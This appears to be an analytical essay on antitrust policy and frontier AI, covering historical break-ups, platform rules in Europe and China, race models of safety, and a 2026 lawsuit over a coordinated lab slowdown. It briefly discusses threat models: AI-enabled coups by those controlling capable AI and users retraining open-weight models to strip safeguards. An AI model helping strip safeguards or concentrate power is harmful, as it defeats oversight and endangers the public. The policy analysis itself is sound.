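Poege (2022), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared chemical technologies by how much the break-up of IG Farben reduced concentration in each. The usual index squares every company's percentage share and adds the results, so splitting a company with 30% of the patents into three with 10% each cuts its contribution from 900 points to 300. Poege found that a 200-point drop was associated with 77% more patents than in technologies where concentration stayed the same. Most of the increase came from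 German companies that had never belonged to IG Farben. The result held after accounting for war damage, dismantled factories and the division of Germany, though statistical controls can't fully separate the effect of the break-up from the rest of the postwar upheaval.

The break-up of IG Farben is a weaker guide to the institute's program than the break-up of AT&T. The Allies separated IG Farben laboratories that often did similar work, which is more like splitting one AI lab into several competing labs. Open Markets wants to separate cloud computing from the businesses that depend on it, much as the 1984 AT&T settlement separated local telephone networks from equipment and long-distance service.

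The critics' best historical evidence is Xerox, which had about 95% of the US market for plain-paper copiers when the FTC accused it of monopolization in 1972. A 1975 settlement required it to license its copier patents, in the United States and abroad, for low royalties or none. According to ITIF, its US market share fell below 14% within four years.

Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, compared closely related technologies that differed in the share of patents the settlement opened up. Other companies filed about 160 more patent applications a year, far exceeding the drop in Xerox's own filings. Almost all of the increase came from established Japanese companies, which developed smaller and cheaper desktop copiers. Mamrak found no statistically significant change among American companies. ITIF acknowledges that American customers benefited from lower prices and better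 machines, but thinks the loss of a leading national industry outweighed these benefits.

However, the institute's cloud proposals, unlike the Xerox remedy, would not give technology to anyone who asked. Its support for open-source AI is closer to the Xerox case, because a Chinese developer could download an American model with published weights and training data as easily as an American startup could.

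### From copiers and telephones to AI

All four studies measure patents or patent citations, which are a rough guide to innovation even in chemistry or electronics and probably a worse one in AI, where labs keep many of their methods secret. But Watzinger and Schnitzer also found that research spending in telecommunications rose after 1984.

Entry costs matter more. About 63% of the extra patents after the AT&T break-up came from companies with patenting experience, most of them already active in closely related technology. The break-up worked well partly because capable rivals were waiting for customers. The platforms have capable rivals in AI too, but many of these rely on them for computing power and capital. The AT&T case shows that separation need not ruin a country's research, but not whether other investors would replace the billions that Amazon, Google and Microsoft now put into AI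 labs.

### Platform rules in Europe and China

The European Union's Digital Markets Act is a more recent test, but of conduct rules rather than break-ups. Five of the seven companies that regulators have designated as gatekeepers are American. ITIF's *Antitrust Undone* describes the past half-century as a natural experiment in which Europe protected decentralized markets, the United States asked for proof of harm, and American technology companies came out ahead. This is a correlation, and the two economies also differ in their capital markets, languages and much else. The DMA became law only in 2022, long after Google and Amazon had become dominant.

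Prince and colleagues blame the DMA for late product launches, a worse version of Google Search and new security risks. Meta did launch its social network Threads in the EU in December 2023, five months after the US, and Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones in 2024, citing the law, before releasing them there the following spring. But companies decide when to launch, and they may have an interest in making a regulation look harmful. The security warning came from Apple, which opposes the rules. None of this evidence measures how the DMA has affected AI research or investment in Europe.

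Prince and colleagues report a measured effect from China, which in 2021 restricted price discrimination, self-preferencing and acquisitions by its own large platforms. A forthcoming study by Rong, Sokol, Zhou and Zhu found about 27% less investment activity and 19% fewer new companies in the industries most exposed to those platforms than in other industries. Sokol and Zhu also co-wrote the industry-funded report, which has three authors. The rules arrived during a wider government campaign against Chinese technology companies, which may account for part of the difference. Still, this is better evidence for the critics than the European delays, because it suggests that limits on large platforms can also discourage investment in smaller companies.

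Rong and colleagues' estimate of the damage done by China's rules fits poorly with the claim that China is winning because it protects its largest companies. ITIF's *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?* denies that China ever cracked down on its technology companies for being too big. It says Alibaba got into trouble because its founder, Jack Ma, defied the Communist Party, and that the government encourages mergers. If the estimate is right, China caught up in AI despite a policy that critics say would be disastrous for the United States.

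### DeepSeek and the national-champion argument

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model that seemed to rival leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund and was not one of China's state-favored companies. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, cites DeepSeek's example to argue against protecting large American companies.

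ITIF draws the opposite lesson. It argues that because China is catching up, the United States can't risk weakening the companies that invented the transformer and built the first big cloud platforms. Yet it also writes that DeepSeek's success "does not vindicate or discredit antitrust policies", which seems right. DeepSeek showed that a company much smaller than Google could build a strong model, but not that a smaller Google would lead to more such companies in the United States.

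Open Markets rejects American dominance as the goal. It favors cooperation with European and British competition authorities and regards a few dominant suppliers as single points of failure. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which is not part of the anti-monopoly movement, has also made a national-security case for competition. The history of AT&T gives some reason for caution about national champions. The Defense Department helped save the company from a break-up in the 1950s, and two decades later its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, still had 82% of the US market for telephone equipment.

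By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the leading American ones, but many American companies were using them. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs said companies choose these open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough for the work. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. That last recommendation is close to the institute's request for public support of open-source AI, despite the risk that Chinese developers would use the results.

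Sources disagree about how China narrowed the gap. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the size of American companies may matter less to the contest than how well they guard access to their models. Wheeler's example would also be weaker, because DeepSeek would owe part of its success to spending by much larger American rivals.

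## Race models and the 2026 slowdown dispute: does competition make AI less safe?

Barnett and ITIF fear that the anti-monopoly approach would slow AI development. Some people concerned with AI safety fear instead that more competition would speed it up and make it careless. They object that rival labs may cut testing to finish first, that more labs are harder to monitor, and that open-weight models give anyone access to dangerous abilities. A related dispute, over whether antitrust law stops the labs from agreeing to slow down, reached a federal court in September 2026.

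### Why rivals might skimp on safety

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, applied the racing argument to the market for large AI models. They wrote that competitive pressure might lead developers to release products faster and spend less on safety research, while a company in a concentrated market has more reason to consider the harm from accidents and misuse. They expected the market for the most capable models to move toward monopoly because training is expensive and each additional use costs little. But they did not conclude that monopoly is desirable, and they warned that it could bring higher prices, captured regulators and an economy that depends on one or two flawed models. They advised keeping the market open to newcomers and perhaps regulating the leading developers like public utilities, which is close to what the Open Markets Institute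 wants for cloud computing.

To see how the pressure works, suppose two equally advanced labs must each decide whether to test their next model thoroughly before release. The invented numbers below show each lab's expected gain, allowing for the chance of an accident.

| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 15, B gets 75 |
| Lab A skips testing | A gets 75, B gets 15 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

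A lab gains 25 by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, the lab gets 75 instead of 50, and if the rival skips, the lab gets 40 instead of 15. Both labs therefore skip and get 40 each, although each would have got 50 if both had tested. A single lab that owned both projects would have no rival to beat, and it would earn 100 by testing both models and 80 by testing neither, so it would test.

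Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

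If no team knows its own skill or any other team's, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(n × e), capped at 1, where μ is the range of skill, n is the number of teams and e is their enmity. With two teams, μ = 1 and complete enmity (e = 1), safety is 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, safety falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. But if the two teams are only half as hostile, or the range of skill is twice as wide, both choose full safety. In the model, the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's skill.

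To use this against Open Markets, critics have to show that its program would put more labs in the race or make them more hostile. Cheaper access to computing power might let more labs compete at the frontier, but canceling the platforms' investments might push some out, if Barnett is right that independent developers need that money. Critics can't easily argue both that ending the partnerships would deprive independent labs of money they need and that it would increase their number.

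Labs also seem to race in today's fairly concentrated market. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

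### What the race models leave out

Neither model includes a penalty for skipping tests. Suppose courts or regulators imposed a penalty of 30 in the example. A lab that skipped tests while its rival ran them would get 45 instead of 75, less than the 50 it would get by testing. If both skipped, each would get 10, less than the 15 a lab would get by testing while its rival skipped. Any expected penalty above 25 makes testing the better choice in both cases. If regulators caught only half of offenders, the fine would have to exceed 50.

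Customers, insurers and journalists can also punish a careless lab. *Racing to the Precipice* treats AI development as a single contest for one prize, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic release new models repeatedly and lose business if one fails badly. But these pressures are weakest against the disasters that worry safety researchers most. A company can't pay for damage far greater than its own value, and lost sales would hardly matter after a catastrophe.

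The example also overstates the single lab's incentive to test, because it assumes the lab bears the full cost of accidents. Suppose skipping tests saves the lab 10 and causes 30 in expected damage, which accounts for the fall from 100 to 80. If 25 of that damage hits people outside the company, the lab ends up with 105 and skips the tests. It would have no rival to offer customers a safer product or expose its mistakes.

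Some safety researchers see concentrated control of AI as a danger in itself. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people with exclusive access to very capable AI could seize power, because they would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Those people could include the leaders of an AI company. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), published on security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, calls the concentration of power around trillion-dollar AI companies the most dangerous impact of AI today. These warnings weaken the case for relying on one dominant lab. They don't show that spinning off Amazon's cloud business would help, since a frontier lab could keep its most capable models to itself no matter who owned the data centers.

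### Monitoring and open-weight models

A regulator can inspect three labs more thoroughly than thirty. If the labs check on each other, the work grows even faster, because three labs form 3 pairs and ten labs form 45. A shared auditor could cover ten labs with ten inspections, but that is still more than three. This is some reason to oppose any policy that adds frontier labs, but the institute's plan to separate cloud companies from AI developers would not by itself add any. A cloud regulator with the power to audit might even make monitoring easier, since it could see which customers were renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. Having several labs also lets them test each other's public models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, which helps outsiders learn about risks.

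The open-weight objection applies mainly to the institute's support for open-source AI. Vipra and Korinek thought open-source models eased worries about concentration but brought growing safety risks, including abuse by malicious actors. A developer can cut off a dangerous user if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A skilled user with the weights can also retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. The institute also wants developers to disclose their training data, which would help researchers look for flaws but could help someone rebuild the model without its protections.

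This is the most direct of the three safety objections, because no later rule can undo the release of an open model. It is also the easiest to answer within the institute's program. Governments could withhold support from open models above a set level of dangerous capability without changing the proposals on cloud computing and partnerships.

### The law against agreeing to slow down

Labs could escape the race by agreeing to test properly or to develop new models more slowly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. A coordinated slowdown looks like a limit on output,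 because competitors would agree to hold products back.

Safety may not be a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. It reasoned that Congress had decided in favor of competition, and that judges could not make an exception for an industry where competition seemed unsafe.

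The complaint that antitrust law prevents a coordinated slowdown is about antitrust law in general, since the ban on cartels did not come from the anti-monopoly movement. Even Robert Bork, who wanted courts to tolerate most mergers and contracts, supported the ban. The complaint concerns Open Markets because the institute opposes an exemption.

The most detailed proposals for allowing safety cooperation come from Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, offers four options:

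- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which ensures that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times as much. The act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would make an exception for restrictions tied to a demonstrated safety risk, with a time limit and outside review.
- Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law.
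- The Justice Department and the FTC could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and describe the kinds of AI safety research they would accept.
- Labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, an advance opinion on a specific plan.

Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk of a pause depends on how it works. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and the other labs then pause work on similar models. If every lab decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but each lab remains free to race ahead. A formal contract would be more effective but the most likely to be illegal. An arrangement in which each lab signs separately with a shared auditor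 falls in between. Notice, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause work, but a plaintiff would use the same features to prove an unlawful agreement.

It is hard to tell how much safety work antitrust law has prevented. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that the 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only public models, possibly for antitrust reasons. It also cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much they could lawfully tell each other about attempts to copy their models. These are signs of caution, but neither is a case of a lab dropping a safety project on legal advice, and companies that want an exemption have a reason to stress their uncertainty. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a practicing lawyer, finds more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate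 suggests.

### The exemption dispute of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that in July Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill with a narrow antitrust exemption for labs that share information about threats. Senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defense bill, Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

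The argument became much more public on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that government mediation would help the labs coordinate and that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust exemption. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

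These statements became the core of a lawsuit, which Stan (2026) describes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. On September 18, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, a proposed class action, in federal court in Northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They want triple damages and a court order against the conduct. Their complaint contains no leaked documents and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk.

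The plaintiffs say the slowdown made their AI subscriptions less valuable. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake or object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege harm to customers, so their case fits the consumer welfare standard at least as well as the anti-monopoly approach.

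To win, the plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Amodei and Altman could have reached similar views separately, and Lehane's "working with" other labs could mean anything from comparing safety tests to promising to delay a model. The plaintiffs would also have to show that better products would have reached them sooner. But even a weak case can be expensive when the possible damages are tripled, and Altman's decision to go ahead without an exemption now looks riskier than when he announced it.

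FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect their lead from newcomers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

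Most antitrust experts who answered a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also rejected an exemption, and many would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies (*AI & Antitrust*, published November 17, 2026). One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited *Professional Engineers* to argue that agencies should not trade competition for safety at all. The Chamber gave no count of the answers and combined "exemption or guidance" in one of its two answer options, so the survey is more useful for the experts' arguments than for how many hold each view. Its results still show that resistance to an exemption extends well beyond the anti-monopoly movement.

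### The institute's alternative and public rules

Open Markets' main reply appeared in Washington Monthly on October 7. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue that the labs can coordinate on safety without one. The Open Markets Institute summarizes their alternative as a broadly representative, government-supervised standards body that would set clear safeguards for frontier AI and preserve competition.

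Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar outside the anti-monopoly movement, reached a similar position in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026). He doubts that a bare agreement to restrain innovation would survive in court, and he does not trust profit-seeking competitors to choose the right pace. He prefers a well-designed standards organization. US courts usually accept reasonable product standards, and members of such an organization may agree not to use or release a product it has identified as unsafe.

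Companies can also use standards bodies to exclude rivals. In the *Allied Tube* case, makers of steel electrical conduit organized votes within a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its building code, regardless of its merits. Large AI labs could similarly write tests that only they could afford to pass. The institute emphasizes broad membership and government supervision, which would make this harder.

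They would not solve every legal problem. A rule against releasing models that fail a specified safety test resembles an ordinary product standard, while a rule that every lab must wait six months looks more like a limit on output. Supreme Court decisions on professional self-regulation, discussed in the Institute for Law & AI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, deny the more lenient review to rules that directly affect price or output. Hanley and Rao's body could probably set safety tests, but it would have trouble ordering a general slowdown unless Congress gave it that power.

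A voluntary body also can't control a lab that doesn't join. In the two-lab example, that lab can still earn 75 by skipping the tests its rival has agreed to run. AI labs already have a voluntary organization, the Frontier Model Forum, but an essay in Lawfare points out that it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

Public rules that bind every lab would address both problems. A large enough penalty makes testing the better choice for each lab, so the labs don't have to trust one another, and a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. For this reason, Felstead considers the cleanest solution to be a statute that forces developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, though also the least likely in the near term. Such a statute would answer most of the racing objection without an antitrust exemption, and it would work whether the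 United States had three frontier labs or ten, provided regulators could inspect them all.

Existing laws fall well short of this. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says laws in California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is only 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue that brings a company under the law. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed stronger federal rules, including outside testing, government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture",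 so public rules face some of the same suspicion as an exemption. Neither the rules nor an exemption would bind developers in China.

Even with a good statute, labs would still need to warn each other quickly about newly discovered dangers. Agency guidance, or an exemption only for sharing such information, like the one in the Banks-Schiff bill, could allow those warnings without letting competitors agree on how fast to improve their products.
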